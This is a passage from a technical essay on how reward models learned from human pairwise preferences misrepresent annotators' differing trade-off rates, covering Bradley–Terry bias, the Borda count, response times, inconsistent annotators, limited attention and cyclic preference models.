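The last figure also depends on how noisy the annotators are. If everyone's choices were much noisier, all the discount factors would approach 0.25 and the rate would approach 1.67. If everyone chose almost without error, each group would influence the rate equally, and it would fall toward 1.25. Hiring more careful annotators would change the reward model's trade-off rate even if nobody's values changed.

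### Which rate a developer should want

The average weights measure total benefit. If an edit raises accuracy by one unit and reduces brevity by 1.5 units, the first group gains 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the second loses 3 − 1 = 2, so the average effect is positive. Under the standard fit, the same edit is a loss, because a unit of accuracy is worth only 1.33 units of brevity.

Aouad and colleagues defend the average with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, social utility must be the sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences both follow the axioms of expected utility, social preferences are indifferent between options whenever everyone is, and people are treated alike. However, the theorem concerns choices between lotteries, while annotators choose between finished answers.

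Averaging people's rates directly gives a result that depends on which way the rates are measured, a flaw that the ratio of average weights lacks. In units of brevity per unit of accuracy, the two groups' rates are 4 and 0.5, with an average of 2.25. In units of accuracy per unit of brevity, the rates are 0.25 and 2, with an average of 1.125, which corresponds to 0.89 units of brevity per unit of accuracy. The results differ because each rests on a different assumption about how to compare people. Rescaling everyone to have the same weight on brevity gives accuracy and brevity weights of (4, 1) and (0.5, 1), whose average implies 2.25, while rescaling everyone to have the same weight on accuracy gives 0.89.

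The figure of 1.67 also rests on an assumption of this kind. Choices reveal each person's weights only in units of that person's noise. If the first group's weights look large because its members read twice as carefully, their weights in common units are (2, 0.5). The average weights are then (1.5, 1.25) and the rate is 1.2, closer to the standard fit than to 1.67. The discount on firm choosers is a bias if they choose firmly because they care more, but partly a correction if they do so because they read more carefully.

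A developer who needs one score for everyone therefore has good reason to use the ratio of average weights, but only if there is evidence that the annotators' noise is comparable. Even then, the edit that reduces brevity by 1.5 units makes half the users worse off, and the developer can't see this from a reward model that gives only the pooled rate.

### The Borda count and the failed axioms

Without normal differences, a result from voting theory describes the fit. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof is short if the model can give every answer its own score and all pairs appear equally often. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for answer i gives

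Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j P(i over j).

The left side increases with an answer's score and the right side is proportional to its Borda count, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers ABC, from best to worst, and 40% rank them BCA. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would score higher than B. If A is the more accurate answer and B the shorter one, including C switches training from favouring accuracy to favouring brevity.

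Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the standard fit with linear scores can also violate two basic axioms. Pareto optimality requires A to score higher than B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted score to agree with every majority if some available score does. When the differences are normally distributed, the fit cannot violate Pareto optimality, because it is a positively weighted average of people's scores, and if all of those scores rank A above B, their average does too.

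It can break the second axiom, as the two groups show. When the groups are the same size, the majority's choice always matches the sign of X·β computed with the average weights, so a score with a rate of 1.67 agrees with every majority. The two groups accept the edit that gives up 1.5 units of brevity with probabilities of 92% and 12%, so 52% of choices overall accept it, but the standard fit favors rejecting it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both axioms.

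### Richer representations and visible cycles

Disagreement can also produce cycles of majorities, as in the two-thirds cycle, and how many of them a reward model encounters depends on how finely it distinguishes answers. Dong and colleagues, who split the excess loss into a part from what the representation misses and a part from what no score can fit, also prove a lower bound on the total:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) C.

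Here e is the mean squared error from treating indistinguishable answers as the same, C is a weighted frequency of cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The bound covers scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the preferences visible through the representation. Adding dimensions to a representation while keeping its earlier distinctions cannot increase e or reduce a lower bound on C.

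Their example gives the three answers in the two-thirds cycle the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model given only the first feature must score the first and third answers the same. Averaged over those two, every preference becomes an even split, which equal scores fit perfectly. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it from the missing feature. When the model is given both features, the cycle is visible in the data, but equal scores are still the best fit. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it now comes from the cycle.

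The richer representation changed the source of the loss but not the total. In general, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because a model with more features can still make the same predictions as one with fewer. Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As predicted, the first part of the loss fell with the number of dimensions and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. If each larger representation includes the smaller ones, that minimum must come from restrictions on the scores or from the fitting procedure. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a short list of attributes can hide disagreement about everything it omits, so a good fit on such a list does not show that people agree.

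### Estimating the whole spread of preferences

A developer could avoid choosing an average by estimating how weights vary across people. Economists do this with the mixed logit, in which each person follows a logit model and the weights follow a distribution, often a normal one.

Normal weights create a problem for trade-off rates because each rate divides by a weight that may be close to zero. Suppose the weight on brevity is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the weight on accuracy is independent with mean 2.5. Only 0.13% of people have a negative weight on brevity, but the density at zero is still positive, at 0.009. About a tenth as many people have weights between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and their rates are about ten times as large. Each further tenfold step toward zero therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely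 many steps. The average rate therefore has no finite value, and the sample average does not converge as the sample grows.

The ratio of average weights is still 1.67, and the median rate is finite. Modellers can also choose a distribution that keeps the denominator away from zero. With independent lognormal weights, for example, every weight is positive and the average rate is finite, but that average depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about the few people who hardly care about brevity.

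Pairwise data may not identify the distribution. Suppose A is the most accurate of three answers, C is the briefest, and B is in between. In one population, half the people rank them ABC and half rank them CBA. In another, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, although only the first consists of two opposed camps.

If people's utilities are linear and the attributes vary continuously, the data contain more information, but estimating an unrestricted distribution is slow. Aouad and colleagues report that the error of the best general methods shrinks like n^(−1/d) with n comparisons and d attributes. With ten attributes, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. Assuming a few distinct groups makes the problem easier, though fast methods typically require the groups' weight vectors to be linearly independent. In a simulation by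 Aouad and colleagues, a model with two groups recovered the average weights better than the standard fit, but performance worsened with three or five groups.

### One comparison per person

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) credits Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) with proving that no amount of data identifies the option with the highest average utility when each person provides one comparison and utilities can vary freely.

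For example, two populations could both pick A over B 52.4% of the time on average. In the first, every person picks A at that rate. In the second, four fifths of people pick A 65% of the time and the rest pick it 2% of the time. With one choice per person, the two datasets look the same. But the average log-odds of picking A, which measure the average utility difference between A and B when everyone has the same noise, are +0.10 in the first population and −0.28 in the second.

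The loss can be large. According to Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Gölz and colleagues proved that in the worst case the best attainable average utility exceeds what any method based on choices alone achieves by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. With β = 10, the factor is 5.

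Repeated comparisons can separate the two populations. If everyone chose twice, A would win both times for 27.5% of people in the first population and 33.8% in the second. For any fixed number of repeats, however, Aiyer and Shao construct two other populations that produce the same data but have opposite average preferences. They prove that detecting gaps in average utility as small as Δ requires a number of repeats that grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, and that this many is enough.

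One of their methods uses a series for the log-odds. If a person picks A with probability p, then

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The term p^k is the chance that A wins k times in a row, so k repeats are enough to estimate it without bias. If A wins W of d repeats, the method estimates the log-odds as H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. On average, this estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of the series. For someone who picks A 90% of the time, the true log-odds are 2.20, and the average estimate is 1.44 with three repeats and 2.01 with ten. Another version of the method chooses the number of repeats at random, and in one set of simulations it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 repeats per person.

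Existing data don't include enough repeats of the same comparison by the same person for this method. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 users of LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, which is fewer than three votes each. The method also assumes that the noise is the same for everyone and independent between repeats. Independence is doubtful when people remember their last answer.

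Rankings of three or more answers would provide several comparisons per person without repeating a question. They would distinguish the two opposed camps from the population without a pattern, because B would come first a third of the time in that population and never in the camps. But rankings would still not determine average utility. With Gumbel noise, the probability of any ranking is a ratio of polynomials in the values e^u, and no weighted sum of such ratios equals a difference in utilities. Two populations can therefore have the same ranking frequencies but different average utilities, for rankings of any fixed length.

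Developers can also compare answers that differ less. When utilities are linear and the attribute difference X is small, the probability of choosing the first answer is approximately 1/2 + X·β/4. Averaging over people gives 1/2 plus a quarter of X times the average weights, so everyone counts equally. In the two-group example, making the differences a quarter as large moves the standard fit from 1.34 to about 1.57, close to the 1.67 of the average weights. However, near-even choices provide little information about the weights, so differences a quarter as large can require up to 16 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

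### Counting majorities

The sign estimator that Aouad and colleagues propose uses only which answer the majority prefers. It picks the weights that most often give the annotator's chosen answer the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap.

The method works only if people's weights are distributed symmetrically around their average, so that each person's deviation is matched by an equal and opposite one. The deviations then cancel, and a majority prefers whichever answer has the higher average utility. The normal distribution used in most mixed logits is symmetric, and so is any population of two equal groups, so the sign estimator recovers the rate of 1.67 in the example. The standard fit is biased even when the weights are symmetric. In another of the paper's examples, half the people have weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1). The second attribute has an average weight of zero,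 but when the attribute differences between answers follow a standard normal distribution, the standard fit gives it about 0.23 times the weight of the first.

Unequal groups break the symmetry. If the group with weights (4, 1) makes up 70% of the annotators, the average weights imply a rate of 2.4. The standard fit gives about 2.0, and the sign estimator gives about 2.6 because it overweights the majority. The error is worse when a minority has intense preferences. In the example where 30% of people prefer B by 100 units, most people prefer A, so the sign estimator makes the same error as the standard fit.

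Maximising agreement is also computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen during training. The error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as much data, compared with 4 times for most estimators. But the exponent does not worsen as the number of attributes grows, unlike the exponent for methods that estimate a whole distribution.

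A realistic test used 200 simulated people, each based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness. A vector of 2,880 weights was then fitted to each person, and the average vector was treated as the truth. The vectors did not have to be distributed symmetrically.

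| Method | Angle from the true average | Disagreement with the true average's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 63° | 12% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | 8% |

When they multiplied the variance of people's weights by 12, the angles rose to 74° and 50°.

The improvement is substantial, but 41° is still a large error for trade-off rates. In the two-group example, an error of only 6° gives the standard fit a rate of 1.34 instead of 1.67. With two attributes, an error of 41° could turn a rate of 1.67 into 0.3 or make the weight on brevity negative. The effect on any particular pair of attributes could be smaller when the error is spread over 2,880 dimensions, but agreement on 92% of choices does not show that it is. Real annotators may also differ from one another more than the simulated people do, or in other ways.

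### Leaving the noise distribution open

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumption that the noise is logistic. In its single-index model, the probability of preferring one answer to another is Ψ(gap), where the gap is the difference in their rewards and Ψ is an unknown increasing function estimated from the data. The answers affect this probability only through the gap.

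That condition holds if people share the same trade-off rates and differ only in how strongly they feel, because averaging σ(k × gap) over people with different strengths k still gives an increasing function of the gap. If attribute differences are normal, the standard fit already gets the rates right, by the same argument from Stein's lemma, so the new method helps with rates only when the differences aren't normal.

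The condition fails when people have different trade-off rates. In the two-group example, an answer that is one unit more accurate than its rival and equally brief has an advantage of 2.5 under the average weights. So does an answer that is 2.5 units more accurate and 2.5 units less brief. Yet annotators would choose the first answer over its rival 86% of the time and the second only 54% of the time, because the groups agree only about the first. No function of the advantage alone can give both probabilities.

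Kallus tested the method with artificial labels. One test trained a small language model on 5,000 prompts, with choices simulated from another model's reward scores. As the simulated noise became less logistic, the standard method's results worsened and the new methods held up better, though Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four runs. Every simulated chooser had the same underlying rewards, so the tests don't show how the methods perform when people's trade-off rates differ.

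Kallus also discusses a weaker assumption, under which the noise may depend on the pair as long as its median is zero. This leads to the maximum score method, introduced by the economist Charles Manski in 1975, which matches signs in the same way as the sign estimator. Signs alone usually cannot determine the size of the gaps in a nonlinear reward, so they do not determine how strongly training should favour one answer. But if signs determine how a smooth score orders all possible answers to a prompt, they also determine its trade-off rates, because any smooth, increasing transformation of the score leaves those rates unchanged.

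### Response times

People usually choose faster when one option is much better, so the time a choice takes helps show how strong the preference is. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology. In this model, a person's evidence starts at zero and drifts at rate v, the difference in utility, with random fluctuations. The person picks one option when the evidence reaches b and the other when it reaches −b.

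The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so without timing the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Echenique and colleagues derive a function that converts each choice and its duration into an estimate of v. The estimate is very noisy for one person, but the average across people is correct for any distribution of preferences, symmetric or not, even with one choice per person. They estimate b from how rare very fast choices are. When there are several attributes, they regress the individual estimates on the attribute differences. This recovers the average weights, which give a trade-off rate of 1.67 in the two-group example.

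They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of weights fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 choices, the angle between the estimate and the target was about 3.6 degrees (cosine about 0.998), compared with about 6.5 degrees for Bradley–Terry (cosine 0.993 to 0.994).

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold b. If thresholds differed, a cautious annotator, who waits for more evidence before choosing, would look like one with weak preferences. Standard datasets of AI answers do not record response times, and if they did, most of the recorded time would be spent reading. The model can allow for time not spent deciding, but for written answers that allowance would have to grow with length. If it were too small, preferences between long answers would look weaker than preferences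 between short ones, and the estimated trade-off rates could depend on length for reasons unrelated to what anyone values.

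## The objection from annotators who contradict themselves

Averaging trade-off rates across people assumes that each person has rates to average. Sixty years of research on surveys and decisions suggests that people often have no settled view before they are asked, and put an answer together from whatever the question brings to mind. If annotators do this too, a reward model fitted to their choices may have no true rate to recover.

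Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to AI feedback. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's survey answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at other times. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot, which can be sincere and still change with the question's wording. Constructed preferences contain some information about values, though it may not carry over to other contexts, while non-attitudes contain none.

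### Intransitive choices and preference reversals

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles in individuals' choices. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed each chance as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices in a first session suggested a cycle. They then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

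One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. For this student, an extra 25 cents outweighed an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but an extra dollar did not outweigh an extra 4/24 chance. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and in five cases the violation of transitivity was statistically significant. Another student described taking the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. An annotator who ignored small differences in accuracy in the same way would seem to care little about accuracy when comparing similar answers and a lot when comparing very different ones.

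In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar expected value, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each bet separately, put a higher price on the riskier one. The rate at which they traded probability for money therefore depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. A reward model fitted to annotators' ratings might likewise imply different trade-off rates from one fitted to the same annotators' choices.

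Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that the cycles prove intransitive preferences. A person whose ranking varies from day to day, like the adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place, can produce a cycle of majorities without ever holding an intransitive preference. They therefore tested Tversky's data, and data from more than 20 other studies, against the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. They found violations roughly 5% of the time, about as often as chance would produce them.

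The student who picked a over e 15% of the time shows why the two tests can disagree. This student chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%. These three rates sum to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.16, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

Ranyard and Taylor later reviewed six replications of Tversky's task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and found that many people's majority choices formed predictable cycles. This confirms Tversky's pattern, but it doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because a person whose ranking varies can also produce such cycles.

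Their reanalysis is only partly reassuring for reward models. One person whose rankings vary is statistically indistinguishable from a group of people who disagree, so a Bradley–Terry fit averages that person's trade-off rates with the same distortions as it does a group's.

### Inconsistent ratings in AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations, and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* deliberately included many borderline cases.

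Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. With a wider pool of candidate pairs, the PRISM figure rose to 55%. Many of these pairs are not contradictions, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and people can reasonably rate different responses differently.

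In 44 cases, a participant gave different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such contradictions are. PRISM participants also rated several responses to an opening prompt together, so a greeting's rating may depend partly on the other responses shown with it.

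They also tested the effect of wording with three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. However, the average ratings of those two prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a real difference between them.

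According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but the detailed results support smaller effects. The mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points, so keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. For the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but keeping only the consistent half flips just 17 labels, or 11.3%.

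This filter groups prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings vary within a theme almost as much as across random sets of prompts. It does not use repeated questions either. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe, so an annotator who rates them all near 100 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes carefully between them. That could explain much of the gap in harm ratings between the two halves.

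*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored information about them, includes a true retest. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

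The sample is very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and it is probably larger because they came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 24 repeats may be ties rather than reversals.

Annotators who repeat their own choices only 68% of the time can still have real preferences. Someone who picks their preferred answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

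### Noise that cancels

Random utility theory predicts that people will vary in this way, and its defenders can reply that the variation need not affect the trade-off rates. Noise that affects all pairs equally shrinks every fitted weight by the same factor, so the rate stays at 4 minutes per error in the example where an error lowers the score by 1.2 and a minute of reading lowers it by 0.3.

Even non-attitudes can leave the rate unchanged. Suppose annotators flip a coin on 30% of pairs, regardless of the answers. The probability of preferring A to B becomes

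0.15 + 0.7 × σ(gap),

where the gap is A's utility minus B's. For small gaps, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so the coin flips multiply both weights by 0.7. The rate stays at 4, although the developer needs about twice as many comparisons for the same precision. A habit of favouring the answer on the left also cancels, provided that developers randomise the order and the habit is equally strong for all pairs.

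Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say it can be defensible to infer a weak preference for A when an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But they object that random utility models do not separate such cases from non-attitudes or from reactions to surface wording. The effect on trade-off rates depends on whether the disturbance affects all attributes equally. Coin-flip answers do, but inattention often affects some attributes more than others.

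### Errors that annotators overlook

An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long, but may need to check a source to find a factual error. Suppose annotators notice factual errors in only half the pairs and always notice reading time. They choose between a short answer with one error and a longer answer with none:

| Extra reading time | P(error-free answer), error noticed | P(error-free answer), error overlooked | Average |
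|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| 4 minutes | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.366 |

Annotators who notice every error split evenly at 4 extra minutes. The pooled choices split evenly at 2, so a developer would conclude that an error is worth 2 minutes.

The same happens to the fitted weights. Where choice probabilities are nearly linear, averaging the two situations halves the weight on errors to 0.6 and leaves the weight on minutes at 0.3, so the estimated rate falls from 4 minutes per error to about 2. The rate can fall further when the answers differ more. For example, it would be about 1.8 if the differences in errors and minutes were independent and standard normal.

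The new rates are still internally consistent. If annotators always notice unsourced claims, which each lower the score by 0.6, one error is now worth one unsourced claim and one unsourced claim is worth 2 minutes, so one error is worth 2 minutes. All the weights have the right sign, and retraining on more data of the same kind would give the same weights. None of the constraints from travel models would correct the rates.

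Training would then favour the wrong answers. With the original weights, an answer with 1 error that takes 2 minutes to read scored −1.8, and an error-free answer that takes 5 minutes scored −1.5. With the new weights, the answer with the error scores −1.2 and the error-free answer still scores −1.5, so the answer with the error ranks higher.

### When attention varies from pair to pair

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies this problem more generally. The starting point is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people pay a cost for information and decide how closely to look. Xing uses the theory to motivate a simple model, rather than deriving the model from it:

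log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B)).

R is the considered reward, the value a person would give an answer after processing all the relevant information. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures attention to that pair. The default η covers everything else that affects the choice, such as the order of the answers or an eye-catching format. In the example of overlooked errors, β is about 1/2 for pairs that differ only in errors and 1 for pairs that differ only in reading time.

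A single score can reproduce these choices exactly if and only if their log-odds meet the Bradley–Terry condition on cycles. The condition holds if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, and the fitted score is then β × R. With equal attention, it also holds if each answer has its own fixed appeal b, such as from a familiar format, but the fitted score is then β × R + b. A single score can therefore fit the data perfectly and still differ from considered reward. The example of overlooked errors also meets the condition if choice probabilities are nearly linear, because a weighted sum with the wrong weights fits it.

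Unequal attention usually breaks the condition, and the fit can then reverse a considered ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have considered rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators compare B with C much more attentively than they compare A with either. One version of the numbers is:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 0.1 | 52.5% |
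| B against C | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right on all three pairs. But if the pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. B scores highest because the fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 54.9% for B and 52.5% for A. If A is more accurate than B in a way that is hard to see, training will favour B.

Collecting more comparisons or using a larger network will not reveal the mistake. Xing proves that, for any choice probabilities, rewards and attention levels, some defaults make the model fit exactly. Even without defaults, many explanations remain. A choice share of 57.4% corresponds to log-odds of 0.3, which could come from a reward gap of 0.3 with full attention (β = 1) or a gap of 3 with β = 0.1. Choices that suggest 2 minutes per error could come from attentive people who value each error at 2 minutes, or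 from people who overlook half the errors and value each at 4.

Low attention makes comparisons less informative even when its level is known. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and the considered gap is 1.2. By Xing's lower bound, the developer needs at least 3 comparisons if β = 1 and at least 226 if β = 0.1. When gaps and attention are small, halving attention roughly quadruples this minimum.

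Real votes contain some cycles. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and the evidence for it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes also pool many prompts and people, so disagreement could have produced the cycles. Finding few cycles doesn't prove that the learned trade-off rates are faithful, because overlooked errors can distort a rate without producing noticeable cycles.

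Separating reward from attention requires other data. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times could therefore show that a comparison was difficult. They are less likely to reveal overlooked errors, because an annotator who does not notice an error has no reason to slow down.

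Changing annotators' attention directly would be a better test. Xing calls for experiments on how evaluation time, access to information and help from AI affect comparisons. For example, a developer could mark the factual errors for a random half of annotators. If the rate rose from 2 minutes to 4, that would suggest the others had overlooked errors, though marking errors might also make them seem more important than they would to a careful reader.

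### Retests, filtering and models with cycles

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This adds little to the cost. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, an agreement rate of 68% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pooling the repeats across annotators could still show whether people are less reliable on some kinds of answers, such as long ones. If they are, that would violate the assumption that noise is unrelated to the attributes.

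Retests cannot detect a stable mistake, because an annotator who overlooks the same error every time makes the same choice again. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

Filtering removes noise but can change the rates. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 comparisons in which participants called one answer much better. If people react strongly when they notice a factual error, this kind of filter keeps a larger share of the pairs in which they noticed one, and moves the rate back towards 4. If they react strongly to formatting, it gives formatting more weight. Removing whole annotators also changes whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has established whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

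Models that allow cycles deal with a different problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B).

Here r is an ordinary score, v(A) is a list of numbers that represents answer A, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the last term. This model can fit the two-thirds cycle, which no single score can, by giving all three answers the same score and spacing their v's equally around a circle of radius 1. The last term for each pair is then k × sin(120°), where k is the size of W's entries. With k = 0.80, this equals ln 2, the log-odds of 2/3.

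An earlier design used only the cyclic term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length of v, such a model cannot represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every answer in them. Adding the ordinary score solves this, because a high enough r(A) can outweigh any cycle. They report that the combined model does better than either part alone, including a gain of 1.23% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with a small model.

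With the cyclic term, a developer can no longer train a language model by maximising one score. Huang and colleagues instead train it towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, this equilibrium gives each of the three answers equally often. Trade-off rates also lose their usual meaning, because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to A's attributes now contains v(B). The number of minutes that makes up for an error in A therefore depends on which answer A is compared with.

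A developer could keep the cyclic term for prediction and calculate the trade-off rates from r alone. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) argue in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that fitting a single score to cyclic data biases the estimated effects of attributes as well as the ranking. This is a reason to model the cyclic part separately, because trade-off rates are ratios of those effects. Their model splits the log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part, lets measured attributes explain some of each, and shrinks the remaining cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. So far, they have applied it to dominance contests between animals.

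But if the cycles come from uneven attention, separating them out does not recover considered reward. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the transitive part of the log-odds is almost identical to the Bradley–Terry fit and still ranks B above A.

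## The objection from goods that have no price

Economists can use fares to express the value of travel time in dollars and compare it with what travellers pay. Nobody buys honesty, kindness, safety or privacy by the unit, so critics doubt that the rates at which a reward model trades them off mean anything. Their reason may be that surveys cannot measure such rates reliably, that some people refuse the exchange at any rate, or that some pairs of options have no correct ranking.

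### What money does in a choice model

A trade-off rate can exist without money. In the running example, one error is worth 2 unsourced claims or 4 minutes of reading. Any attribute with a nonzero weight can serve as the common measure, and switching to another changes the units but not how much of one attribute offsets a given amount of another.

Money has practical advantages. An analyst can raise a price by 10 cents at a time until people change their minds. Nearly everyone prefers paying less, so the sign of money's weight is known in advance. People also have daily practice trading money for other things, and their purchases leave records that an analyst can compare with a survey. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, mentions a study that could detect that surveys underpredicted how many drivers would pay a toll because the toll roads already existed.

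The qualities of a written answer have few of these advantages. More caution may improve an answer about drug doses and worsen one about cooking, so the sign of its effect is uncertain. How much kindness one point on a ten-point scale represents depends on the rater, and changing the language model that rated the attributes changed most of the trade-off rates implied by Go and colleagues' weights. People do choose between chatbots, but each chatbot combines many qualities, so those choices are weak evidence of how much honesty anyone would give up for kindness.

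### Surveys that ask for a price

Environmental economists have faced this problem for decades. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, many of the people who cared about the damage had never visited the area and never would. Economists measure the value of such concern with contingent valuation, a survey that describes a programme and asks people what they would pay for it. In a study for the state of Alaska, Carson and colleagues estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Other economists put the loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million.

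Exxon funded experiments on whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were dying. They told different groups that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment | Respondents | Mean payment per bird |
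|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 | 0.04 cents |

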